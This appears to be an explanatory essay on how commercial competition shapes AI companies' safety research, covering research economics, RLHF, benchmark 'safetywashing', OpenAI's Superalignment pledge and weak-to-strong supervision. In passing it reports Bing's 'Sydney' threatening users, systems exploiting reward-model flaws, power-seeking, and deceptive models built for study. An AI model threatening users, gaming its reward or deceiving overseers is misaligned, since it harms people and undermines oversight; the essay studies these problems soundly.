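# Long-horizon alignment research and product-relevant safety work under commercial competition

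## The claim and the economic argument behind it

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, whether through misuse or through behavior their developers did not intend. Much of it takes place inside the companies that build the most capable systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies also sell products, seek investment and compete with one another. Their safety researchers share budgets and processors with the colleagues building the next model.

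The claim is that competition for customers and investors leads AI companies to keep people and computing power on safety work that improves current products, and to take them away from research on future, more capable systems. This is narrower than the charge that AI companies have stopped caring about safety, which Salib (2024) made in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* after OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, a group working on the control of future systems. Under the narrower claim, a company can spend heavily and sincerely on safety and still do very little research on the systems it expects to build in five years.

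### Horizon, product relevance and survival

Long-horizon alignment research aims to keep future, more capable AI systems acting as intended, and its results may not be needed for years. Product-relevant safety work changes how a current or imminent product behaves, sells or complies with rules. Both differ from capability research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more. All three need compute, the processor time that companies use to train, run and study models. Compute is the main resource that research teams compete for.

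The time horizon of safety research and its relevance to products vary independently, though discussions often conflate them. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) surveys the kinds of safety research that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI publish, and its categories include an example of each combination. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people, or a model of their judgements, prefer, is near-term and product-relevant because companies already use it and it makes chatbots more helpful as well as less offensive. Safety by design, by contrast, covers attempts to build AI on some basis other than today's trained neural networks, for instance with mathematical proofs that a system stays below a chosen level of risk. Delaney and colleagues describe it as a speculative, longer-term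 bet that seems unlikely to improve current or near-future products.

Interpretability, the study of what a model's internal computations represent and do, is long-horizon work with some product relevance. Its main promise is that developers could one day check whether a very capable system is deceiving them. In the meantime, it may help engineers design better models and companies comply with rules that require explainable decisions. Near-term work with little product relevance is easier to overlook. For example, algorithms that set fuel prices already show some signs of collusion, at consumers' expense. Research on preventing this would address a present harm, but preventing collusion gives vendors of pricing agents nothing extra to sell. And when several companies' systems jointly cause damage, it is hard to determine which company should be held responsible.

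The economics of science has a precedent for keeping the two dimensions apart. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), Richard Nelson wrote that when he published his influential 1959 paper on basic research, he still half believed that such research proceeds with little interest in practical use. His study of the transistor changed his mind. He adopted Donald Stokes's term "Pasteur's Quadrant" for fields such as oncology and materials science, where researchers seek deep understanding with particular practical problems in mind. Industrial research executives in two surveys mostly named such fields when asked which academic fields had helped them most.

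Whether a line of research has survived also depends on how survival is measured. The simplest measure is headcount. Compute is a separate measure, because a fully staffed team that cannot run experiments on large models can do only part of its job. Some companies have therefore promised reserved compute, a share set aside for safety research that they cannot reassign at will. A third measure is authority over releases. Release review is testing and risk assessment that can delay, restrict or stop a product release. Reviewers may lose this authority but keep their jobs and equipment if managers stop waiting for their findings.

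Researchers can lose the freedom to publish even while their research continues. Delaney and colleagues list respectable reasons for restricting publication: results on resisting attacks may help attackers, and results that make models more capable as well as safer may help competitors. The last measure is continuity, meaning that the same people, or their successors, pursue the same question through reorganisations. If a company disbands a team and moves its members into product groups, headcount stays the same, but the programme may have ended.

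### Why a competing firm would choose the nearer project

Suppose a company can fund only one of two safety projects. One would bring in income later than the other, which makes that income worth less. Delay alone need not rule out the slower project, since companies build factories and develop drugs that take many years to pay off. But under competition, the company may lose its customers, investors or best staff to a rival before the results come in, leaving the results of little use to it. If the company does last, its rivals share the benefit, because they can read the paper, hire the researcher or copy the method.

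Nelson's 1959 paper, "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research", contains most of these steps. A basic research finding is often most valuable in other research that its sponsor could not have predicted, and the sponsor can seldom charge for that use, so society gains more than the sponsor does. Nelson added that firms worried about near-term survival may find the wait for results too long, and that firms that cannot spread their risks will undervalue uncertain projects. He expected firms with a broad technological base to do basic research, because they could use results in whatever area they appeared.

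Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, generalized the argument. He expected private firms to underinvest in research for three reasons. First, research is risky, and insuring inventors against failure would weaken their incentive to succeed. Second, knowledge is hard to own. Using it tends to reveal it, staff take it with them when they change firms, and buyers cannot judge its value until they have seen it, at which point they have it without paying. Third, knowledge has increasing returns in use, since one discovery can serve any number of users at almost no extra cost. The most efficient price is therefore close to zero, but a price of zero would give nobody a reward for making the discovery. Arrow expected the shortfall to be greatest for basic research, whose output is used only as an input to further research.

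Long-horizon alignment research resembles basic research in this respect. Much of what it produces is evidence about which methods work, which is useful mainly to other researchers. It also has a disadvantage that Nelson and Arrow did not need to consider. If the work prevents an accident, most of the people it protects will never have been customers of the company that paid for it.

### A worked example

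A hypothetical case shows how the steps combine. Project A improves the safety of a current product and earns the firm $10 million a year for three years. Project B concerns future systems. It has a 50 per cent chance of producing a $200 million benefit in year six, and the firm can capture a fifth of that benefit. The firm discounts future income at 10 per cent a year and has an 80 per cent chance each year of staying competitive. Once it falls behind, it earns nothing more from either project.

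A payment due in year *t* is then worth (0.8 ÷ 1.1)^*t* of its face value today, or about 0.727^*t*. Project A is worth $10 million × (0.727 + 0.529 + 0.385) to the firm, or about $16.4 million. Project B has an expected benefit of $100 million, and the firm's fifth of that is worth $20 million × 0.727^6, or about $3.0 million, so the firm chooses A.

Society discounts at the same 10 per cent but avoids the other two losses. Others can use the finding even if the firm that paid for it has stopped competing, and benefits to rivals also count. A is therefore worth about $24.9 million to society and B about $56.4 million.

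| Losses that apply | Value of A ($ million) | Value of B ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Falling behind and sharing with rivals (the firm) | 16.4 | 3.0 |
| Falling behind only | 16.4 | 14.8 |
| Sharing with rivals only | 24.9 | 11.3 |
| Neither (society) | 24.9 | 56.4 |

Either loss is enough to reverse society's ranking, but the small share that the firm captures has the larger effect. That loss alone makes A worth more than twice as much as B. With only the risk of falling behind, A is worth slightly more than B, and the two would be equal if the yearly chance of staying competitive were about 82 per cent instead of 80. The discount rate matters least. A firm that did not discount the future at all would still prefer A, at $19.5 million to $5.2 million, so the choice can be explained without assuming that managers are impatient.

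Two assumptions in the example make the argument look stronger. The first is that only the firm benefits from Project A, but a safer product also spares the public some harm and gives rivals something to imitate. The second is that the firm can estimate B's chances. Nelson came to think that this assumption was the weak point of his own early work and of Arrow's, because in many real cases the researchers did not even imagine the path their work eventually took, let alone assign it a probability. Managers who cannot estimate B's chances may treat them as zero, or they may fund B on a hunch that no calculation would support.

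### Does competition make it worse?

Arrow expected private enterprise in general to underinvest in research. The claim about AI companies also requires that competition make this worse, and the two founding papers disagree about whether it does. Nelson thought that firms in competitive markets would avoid research that did not quickly yield a patent, and that a monopolist would be better able to hold knowledge until it became useful. Arrow reached the opposite conclusion by comparing the gains from a cost-saving invention. A monopolist gains only the increase over the profits it already had. An inventor who licenses the same invention to a competitive industry has no old profits to subtract, and so has more to gain.

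But Arrow's comparison set aside the difficulty of collecting payment for knowledge. He accepted that a monopolist might have the stronger incentive if it could collect more of the value, and in the worked example the uncollected value is the main problem. Suppose a dominant firm has a 95 per cent chance each year of keeping its position. If it captures one-fifth of the benefit, it still prefers A, at $22.5 million to $8.3 million for B. It would switch to B only if it could also capture more than about 54 per cent of the benefit. A secure market position therefore helps long-horizon research mainly when the firm can keep what it learns to itself, and secrecy about safety methods obviously harms everyone else.

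The history of industrial laboratories broadly fits the argument. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2018), in *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, matched more than 4,000 publicly traded American firms to their employees' scientific articles and patents from 1980 to 2006. Among firms that published at all, the average number of articles a year fell by about 60 per cent, while average patenting roughly doubled. New firms that did little science account for a considerable part of the fall, but firms with established research programmes also cut back, from about 19 articles a year to about 14 over a decade. Output fell mostly in the better journals and hardly changed in the lowest quarter. IBM's publications rose from 594 in 1981 to 1,212 in 1992, then fell to 602 by 2006, when the company took out 3,626 patents.

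Article counts are an imperfect measure of research, and Arora and colleagues tested two explanations for why the count had fallen. If research had merely become more expensive, a firm's existing scientific knowledge should have become more valuable, because it would cost more to replace. If research had come to benefit the firm less, that knowledge should have lost value. They estimated its value from share prices and acquisition prices and found that it had dropped, while the value of patents had held steady. Inventions drew on science as much as before, so science seems to have remained useful to society while becoming less profitable for the firms that had funded it.

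This is good evidence that large companies can withdraw from research that still matters, but much weaker evidence that competition was the cause. An earlier version, *Killing the Golden Goose?* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2015), associated the decline with globalization and narrower firm scope. The published article discusses such causes without testing them. It calls the theoretical effect of competition ambiguous, because competition reduces the margins that pay for research, but innovation may be the only way to escape it. It cites conflicting studies of Chinese import competition, in which European firms patented more under pressure and American firms patented less. It also describes a more benign possibility, a division of labour in which universities and start-ups do the research and large firms buy the results.

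That division of labour could work better for some kinds of AI safety research than for others. Delaney and colleagues think that academics are well placed to study interpretability, since developing better techniques does not require the largest models. But Salib points out that safety researchers also need to study the leading company's systems, which outsiders can see only on the company's terms.

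AI companies have no data series comparable to the 26 years of articles and patents. Delaney and colleagues found 80 relevant papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Enhancing human feedback accounted for 39 per cent of them and safety by design for 3 per cent. Within work on human feedback, they expected companies to concentrate on methods like RLHF, because the benefits are quicker and more likely. They expected less interest in debate, a form of scalable oversight in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot reliably judge unaided. All of this fits the claim better than the figure for interpretability, which came second with 24 per cent of the papers even though its benefits are distant. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, so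 one company's history and convictions may explain that figure better than any general incentive.

### When safety costs speed

In the worked example the long-horizon project is only a poor investment, but safety work can also slow a company down. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that situation as a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random value between 0 and some maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works as hoped with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

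In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all *n* teams choose the same *s* in equilibrium. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team also runs an extra risk of *ε* in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If that figure exceeds 1, the teams choose full safety.

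With *µ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams settle at a safety level of one half and five teams at one fifth, so the probability of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60 per cent for five. If two teams can see each other's capabilities, the probability of disaster at full enmity rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a team with a narrow lead now knows that it must take risks to stay ahead. Adding teams makes the outcome safer, however, when each team knows only its own capability and capability counts for much more than risk-taking, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that neglected safety.

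The model is deliberately simple, with a single race and a single winner. Its more serious limit here is that it treats safety only as an alignment tax, meaning the performance, time or money a developer gives up to make a system behave as intended. It leaves out techniques that make a system both safer and more attractive to customers, and it does not distinguish research that becomes useful next month from research that becomes useful in ten years. Taken at face value, it predicts pressure on whatever slows a company down, which fits release review of a current product better than a few researchers working on a remote problem with a modest budget.

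### Replies to the argument

There are several ways to accept the arithmetic but dispute its inputs. The most practical is to count the benefits of research for recruitment. Arora and colleagues note that permission to publish helps firms recruit more talented researchers, and Delaney and colleagues make a similar point about interpretability, whose successes technical candidates can recognise even if customers cannot. In the worked example, side benefits worth about $5.9 million a year over the six years would make Project B as valuable as Project A. A company that pays large sums to attract a handful of researchers might find that plausible. However, this argument doesn't apply to research whose results the company keeps secret.

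Regulation offers another reason to start early. A company that already understands its models will find it easier to comply if governments demand explanations of automated decisions, and stricter rules may even give it an advantage over competitors. But Delaney and colleagues also describe the opposite incentive. Some researchers build small models with dangerous traits, such as deceptiveness, to study them. The prospect of regulation may discourage this work, which could supply evidence for new rules and expose the company to liability by showing that it knew of a danger.

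A firm can also lose its position through its own failures. An early version of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which called itself "Sydney", threatened some users and damaged the company's reputation. Research that prevents such episodes raises the 80 per cent in the example. Customers notice failures in the products they use, so this reply mostly supports work on current systems. It would extend to long-horizon research if the behaviour it anticipates began to appear in products. One example is power-seeking, a system's tendency to acquire resources or influence as a means to its goals. In 2024, Delaney and colleagues expected that companies would have a more immediate reason to study it once their systems displayed it.

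The last reply is that a profitable company can pay for the research itself. Arrow observed that a large corporation with many small projects acts as its own insurance company, since no single failure can hurt it much. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *R&D is a huge externality, so why do markets do so much*, adds that even an owner close to retirement should care about distant results, because the sale price of a company reflects its future prospects. Together these points weaken the arguments from risk and impatience, but they don't change the share of the benefits that the company captures. A buyer will pay for what the company can expect to earn from a discovery, and benefits that go to rivals and the public add nothing to the price. High profits make long-horizon research affordable, but someone inside the company still has to want to fund it.

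### Four possible explanations

If competition does favor some kinds of safety work over others, the economic argument's first explanation is how long the work takes to pay off. If that explanation is right, work that delivers results within a product cycle should keep its resources even if it generates no sales, and research on future systems should shrink even if it has attractive by-products.

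Judging research by its usefulness to the product leads to a different forecast for a field like interpretability. Long-horizon research could last for many years if it regularly helped engineers or impressed customers. Work on present harms would be vulnerable whenever a fix brought the company no advantage.

The racing model singles out the power to delay a release. A team whose findings can hold back a launch slows the company relative to its rivals, however relevant its work is to the product. Research on a remote problem might then be among the safer jobs in the company because it doesn't delay launches, but it would come under pressure once its results gave someone grounds to stop a release.

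Internal sponsorship means that a founder, a chief scientist or a board member defends the work when the company divides its money and compute. Delaney and colleagues left these people's values out of their analysis because it was unclear how those values would translate into a choice among research areas, though reducing large-scale AI risks was an important motive for founding all three companies. If sponsorship decides the outcome, cuts should follow departures and reorganisations more closely than changes in the market, and companies under similar competitive pressure should treat the same kind of research quite differently.

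## Reinforcement learning from human feedback: research for future systems that became a product method

RLHF is now an ordinary part of building chatbots, but it began as research aimed at much more capable systems. Delaney and colleagues note that its developers intended it as a safety technique. Customers came to want it, though alignment researchers had produced it for other reasons. RLHF is a useful test of the claim about competition because its developers also had a harder problem in mind, and RLHF and work on that problem can be followed separately.

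### Learning a goal from comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. This works when someone can write the reward down, as with the score in a video game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addressed tasks where nobody can write it down, such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. A programmer could write a formula that roughly describes a clean table, but the system might satisfy the formula without doing what anyone wanted. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, thought this difficulty lay behind wider concerns about AI systems whose objectives diverge from human values.

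A person could in principle score everything the system does, but such systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues instead trained a reward model, a second network that predicts people's judgements, and let it do the scoring. A person watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one, called it a tie or declined to compare them. The reward model gives each clip a total score *R* and converts the two scores into a probability that the person will prefer clip A to clip B:

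P(A preferred to B) = exp(*R*_A) ÷ (exp(*R*_A) + exp(*R*_B))

Only the difference between the scores matters, as with chess ratings. If A scores one point more than B, the predicted probability is about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce its loss, which for a single comparison is:

loss = −log P(the clip that the person preferred)

The loss is about 0.31 if the person chooses A and about 1.31 if they choose B. Choosing B also changes the reward model more. Meanwhile, reinforcement learning trains the system to maximise the predicted reward, and the system's new behaviour supplies new clips to compare.

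People gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the system's interactions. The system learned most of the tasks, which came from Atari games and simulated robotics, with between fifteen minutes and five hours of a non-expert's time. In the robotics experiments, contractors made 700 comparisons at three to five seconds each, which took less than an hour in total. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot also learned to do a backflip, which is hard to describe in a reward formula.

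The contractors had to keep judging while the system learned, because fresh comparisons stopped it from exploiting flaws in the reward model. RLHF removed the need for a person to define or demonstrate good behaviour, but still needed someone who could recognise it. Almost anyone can recognise a backflip, but it is much harder to judge a long computer program or a scientific argument produced by a system that knows more than its supervisor.

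### The move into products

Christiano had expected this limitation from the start. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), he wrote that he had expected simple versions of human evaluation to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to evaluate and a system might behave well until it was too late to correct it. He had hoped to get RLHF working on language models in the first half of 2018 and to have a prototype of amplification by the end of that year. Amplification lets a person work with many copies of a trusted AI system and then trains a stronger system to imitate the whole team. He wrote that both timelines were too optimistic by a factor of about two and a half.

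OpenAI's researchers completed their first RLHF project on language models in 2019, then improved the method until it seemed ready for production. Some of them then began applying it to products, and that effort became a separate team under Ryan Lowe. Work also began on tasks where people needed AI systems to help them solve parts of a problem. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theory, and Jan Leike took over his team.

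The product effort led to InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, began with GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained to predict the next word of internet text and which often ignored what users asked for. They trained it in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
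2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs. The reward model learned from each pair with the loss −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*_w) − *r*(*x*, *y*_l)), where *r* is its score, *x* the prompt, *y*_w the preferred answer and *y*_l the other one. The function σ turns the difference into a probability, so this is the 2017 loss applied to text.
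3. Reinforcement learning trained the model to produce answers with a high score, minus a penalty for drifting from the model that step 1 had produced.

In the third step, the model maximises the average value of

*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log(π(*y* | *x*) ÷ π₀(*y* | *x*))

Here π is the probability that the new model gives the answer, π₀ is the probability that the step 1 model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If an answer has become ten times as likely, the penalty is about 2.3β. Without a penalty, the new model could drift towards answers that the reward model scores too highly.

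Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time. Steps 1 and 3 took less than 2 per cent of the compute OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for OpenAI's customers' tasks, investing more in aligning existing models was better value than training larger ones.

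The safety results were more mixed. On tasks where an answer should rely only on the text supplied, InstructGPT made up information 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. It produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but about as many without that request. When asked for toxic text, its outputs were much more toxic than GPT-3's, and it was no less biased overall. The researchers had told contractors to put helpfulness first during training, and considered the model's tendency to follow harmful instructions perhaps its greatest limitation.

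After RLHF, the model did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, a loss known as an alignment tax. These tests included SQuAD and DROP, which ask questions about a passage, HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, and translation from French to English. Strengthening the penalty β did not fully restore performance on SQuAD and DROP, and it lowered the answers' scores from the reward model. Mixing in some of GPT-3's original training worked better. It reduced the losses on every test and took the model past GPT-3 on HellaSwag, though the model still lagged on translation, DROP and a later version of SQuAD. Contractors liked its answers about as much as before.

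Ouyang and colleagues presented RLHF's low alignment tax as good news, because developers might not adopt a technique with a high one. The racing model of Armstrong and colleagues left out cases like RLHF, in which a company gave up very little to use an alignment technique and customers got a better product.

### Did RLHF speed up AI?

This success troubled some people in AI safety, who thought that RLHF had made AI systems more profitable and so brought dangerous ones closer. Christiano replied to them in his 2023 post, mainly arguing that researchers can't do much about difficult alignment problems until they have implemented the basic solutions. Proposals such as debate also rely on learning from expensive human judgements, so they need much of the same machinery. Researchers could also find out which predicted failures actually occur by building real systems.

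Christiano thought RLHF had done only modest harm by speeding up AI progress, because other methods, including imitation of good answers, worked nearly as well, and companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. He guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

A critic replying to the post thought this estimate was far too low. ChatGPT had appeared two months earlier and, in the critic's view, differed from GPT-3 mainly in its use of RLHF. The critic argued that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft, and that this had advanced capability research as much as about $10 billion of investment. Christiano attributed ChatGPT's reception to other factors: users could talk to it directly, it was easy to try, and the public hadn't noticed how much models had improved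 since GPT-3.

Their views moved closer once they compared figures. The critic put total AI investment at between $200 billion and $500 billion a year, so an extra $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano was willing to accept that. He estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks. The critic estimated eight to sixteen weeks, partly because the extra money seemed likely to go to companies trying to build very general systems. Nobody had data that could settle the difference.

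InstructGPT offers some evidence on whether imitation would have done as well as RLHF. Contractors preferred its answers to those of the imitation-only model about 73 per cent of the time. That is a clear advantage, but it doesn't show how much people would have paid for RLHF. The critic also pointed to Bing Chat, whose threatening "Sydney" persona had reportedly emerged from training without RLHF. But this account was guesswork, and other participants thought that Microsoft had simply trained it badly.

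Christiano's belief that companies would have developed RLHF anyway matters more to the claim about competition than the size of the acceleration does. If he was right, safety researchers developed early a method that commercial demand would have produced later. Some participants in these debates concluded that safety researchers should leave human feedback to product developers and work on the problems it would not solve.

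### What safety benchmarks measure

That advice requires a way to tell which safety problems product development will solve. Ren, Basart and colleagues proposed one in *Safetywashing* (2024). They used "safetywashing" to mean presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety, and they tested how easily common safety benchmarks could be used to do this.

Ren and colleagues took the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They used principal component analysis to find the single combination of scores that best separated the models. This capability score accounted for 70.8 per cent of the variation in the results. They then calculated its Spearman correlation, a measure of how closely two rankings agree, with each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100 per cent means the rankings are identical, and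 they treated anything below 40 per cent as low. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. They also made a similar comparison with training compute for the 21 models whose compute they could estimate.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability (%) | Correlation with compute (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages | 88.8 | 91.6 |
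| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2 | 83.1 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people are likely to prefer | 78.7 | 79.8 |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7 | 77.2 |
| Chatbot Arena | Wins users' votes against other models | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to bypass its safeguards | −31.4 | −15.2 |
| Sycophancy | Does not simply repeat the user's opinion | −66.8 | −66.8 |
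| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5 | −91.1 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks, including both tests of human preference, correlated strongly with capability. A company can therefore raise its "alignment" score by training a larger model. More capable models did worse on sycophancy and dangerous knowledge, and slightly worse against jailbreaks.

Researchers use QuALITY and GPQA in experiments on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems whose work people can't judge, which RLHF leaves open. Ren and colleagues report that by 2024 people increasingly used the term for work on improving mathematical performance. If so, a company could expand its scalable oversight research without learning how to supervise such systems.

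The study by Ren and colleagues doesn't rule out a safety benefit from RLHF itself. On TruthfulQA, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues compared models with the same architecture, so greater scale cannot explain the gain. Ren and colleagues also did not examine interpretability, which had no well-established benchmark.

The version of *Safetywashing* published by NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, recommends that safety research concentrate on metrics that do not closely track scale. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum post summarising the study, adds that capability teams could handle the rest. The researchers worried that a company automating its own AI research might give safety only a small compute budget, and that safety researchers might spend it on goals that amount to making models more intelligent.

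A commenter on the post objected that the correlations reflect the history of the models as much as the benchmarks. Newer models tend to be more capable, and their developers have probably applied more safety research to them, so capability and safety scores would rise together even if capability did not improve safety. A different choice of models could also change the result. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations did not show causation and might not hold for later models, but defended them as a starting point for deciding which problems will persist, which seems fair. The models in the study, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, are now old, and the post warned that truthfulness had tracked capability less closely among weaker models.

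### What happened to the harder problem

Companies extended RLHF with reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model takes over much of the judging and compares answers with written principles. One version, Constitutional AI, uses a fixed "constitution" that people write in advance. This saves human labour and helps to prevent offensive replies, so it has the same commercial appeal as RLHF. Delaney and colleagues judged in 2024 that debate and amplification were still too early in their development to help with deployed systems. OpenAI's Superalignment team tested a different approach, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one.

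Christiano's account suggests a cause for the difference other than competition. He had expected debate and related methods to start working on fairly small language models, and he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. He considered this the best argument against the value of his early work, since researchers could have waited for larger models. Some of the delay therefore came from the difficulty of the research and would have occurred even in a company with no competitors.

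Outsiders also have trouble measuring how much effort each problem receives. Delaney and colleagues assigned 39 per cent of company safety papers to human feedback, a category that combines RLHF, AI feedback and debate. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that greater transparency about RLHF would make progress on its problems easier to track.

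The early history of RLHF counts against a simple version of the claim. In 2017 the method was years from any product, yet two rival laboratories let their researchers develop it together. Internal support mattered at that stage. Christiano had considered starting with simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real people. By 2022 RLHF no longer depended on that kind of support, because it made the product better at little cost. It became useful and began to produce quick results at the same time, so it is impossible to tell from this case which of the two protected it.

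Neither advantage automatically carried over to research on supervising superhuman systems. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their work did not directly face problems that arise only with such systems, though they valued what they could learn from real customers. This evidence is limited because customers can report a bad answer only if they can tell it is bad.

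## OpenAI's Superalignment team and the 20% compute pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI formed the Superalignment team to work on how people could supervise AI systems whose work they cannot judge, the problem that RLHF had left open. It promised the effort a fifth of its compute. By late May 2024 OpenAI had disbanded the team, and people familiar with its work said that it had received only a small part of that compute.

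### The announcement

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever set out the plan in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) and led the new team. Leike was OpenAI's head of alignment and had taken over Christiano's team in 2021. Sutskever was a co-founder, chief scientist and board member. Most of the previous alignment team joined them, according to a tweet by Leike quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Superalignment was therefore partly a more ambitious continuation of a group that already worked on human feedback and on using AI to help people evaluate AI.

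Leike and Sutskever used "superintelligence" for systems much smarter than people. They thought such systems could arrive within the decade and did not expect RLHF to work on them. They aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years, by July 2027. A solution would have to include evidence and arguments that convinced other machine learning and safety researchers. They called the goal incredibly ambitious and did not promise to reach it.

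Their plan was to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, and then to run it on vast amounts of compute. Before anyone could trust such a system with the job, the team would need three things:

1. A way to train it on tasks that people find hard to evaluate. Other AI systems could help with the evaluation, and the team also wanted to understand how a model extends what it has learned to tasks that nobody can supervise.
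2. A way to check the result, by automating the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in the model's internal computations.
3. A test of the whole process. The team would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether its methods caught the worst of them.

The plan required compute, so the pledge was central to it. The announcement contains two versions of the pledge. In the opening paragraph, OpenAI says it is starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it pledges "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of aligning superintelligence. It also calls the team its "chief basic research bet" there, but adds that it expects many other teams to contribute.

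Neither version gives the amount in processors or a delivery schedule. But OpenAI described the new team's work as additional to its existing efforts to make current models like ChatGPT safer, so a reader in 2023 would have had little reason to think that product safety would count towards the 20 per cent.

In December 2023 OpenAI also announced $10 million in grants for outside researchers working on the same problem. Grants can fund researchers who would never join the company, but as Salib pointed out, outsiders get access to a leading company's systems only on the company's terms.

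### A weak supervisor and a strong student

The team published its best-known experiment in the same month. People supervising a superhuman system would be less capable than the system, and nobody can yet test that situation directly. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied an analogy in which a small language model stood in for the people and a larger one for the superhuman system. For each task they did the following:

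1. They trained the small model on correct answers. This model became the weak supervisor, and its predictions on new examples, mistakes included, became the labels for the next step.
2. They trained the large model, the student, on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers, which showed how well it could do with perfect supervision.

If the student merely copied its supervisor, it would do no better than the supervisor. But a large model has already learned a great deal from its original training on text. Imperfect labels might be enough to show it which task people want done, after which it could rely on its own knowledge. Burns and colleagues measured this with the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

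PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) ÷ (score with correct answers − supervisor's score)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60 per cent of answers right and the large model gets 90 per cent after training on correct answers. A student that scores 75 per cent has recovered half the gap, so its PGR is 50 per cent. A PGR of zero means the student is no better than its supervisor.

The models came from the same family as GPT-4, and the largest had used about ten million times as much training compute as the smallest. The researchers tried them on 22 standard language tests on subjects such as ethics and common sense, all converted into two-way choices. They also tried them on choosing the best move in chess puzzles and on the reward-modelling step of RLHF, for which they used data from ChatGPT's training.

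| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| Language tests | About 50% when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers: nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors; above 40% for some pairs close in size | Training through two models of intermediate size |
| ChatGPT reward modelling | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% | Some extra training without labels; intermediate models gave no improvement |

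The method that worked best on the language tests added a term to the training loss that strengthened the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical PGR from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent. When the two models were close in size, it made little difference or hurt performance.

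Students also learned some of their supervisors' mistakes. In reward modelling, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the examples once. Stopping training at the peak would have improved PGR by about 5 percentage points, but the researchers could find the peak only by checking against correct answers, which will not exist for tasks beyond human judgement. More encouragingly, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones.

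Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. Their weakest result came from the task closest to OpenAI's product. They also named two ways the analogy could mislead. Future models will probably have learned a lot about how people judge things, so they may imitate a human supervisor's errors more easily than today's models imitate a small model's. The models in the experiment had also been trained on text by people who could already do these tasks, and knowledge that no person has might be much harder to draw out.

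Other researchers have since worked out some of the theory. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's errors, which depend mainly on the quality of the supervisor and the choice of training objective. It recommends starting with an accurate, well-calibrated supervisor and not training the student for too long on the supervisor's labels. These findings fit what the OpenAI team had seen.

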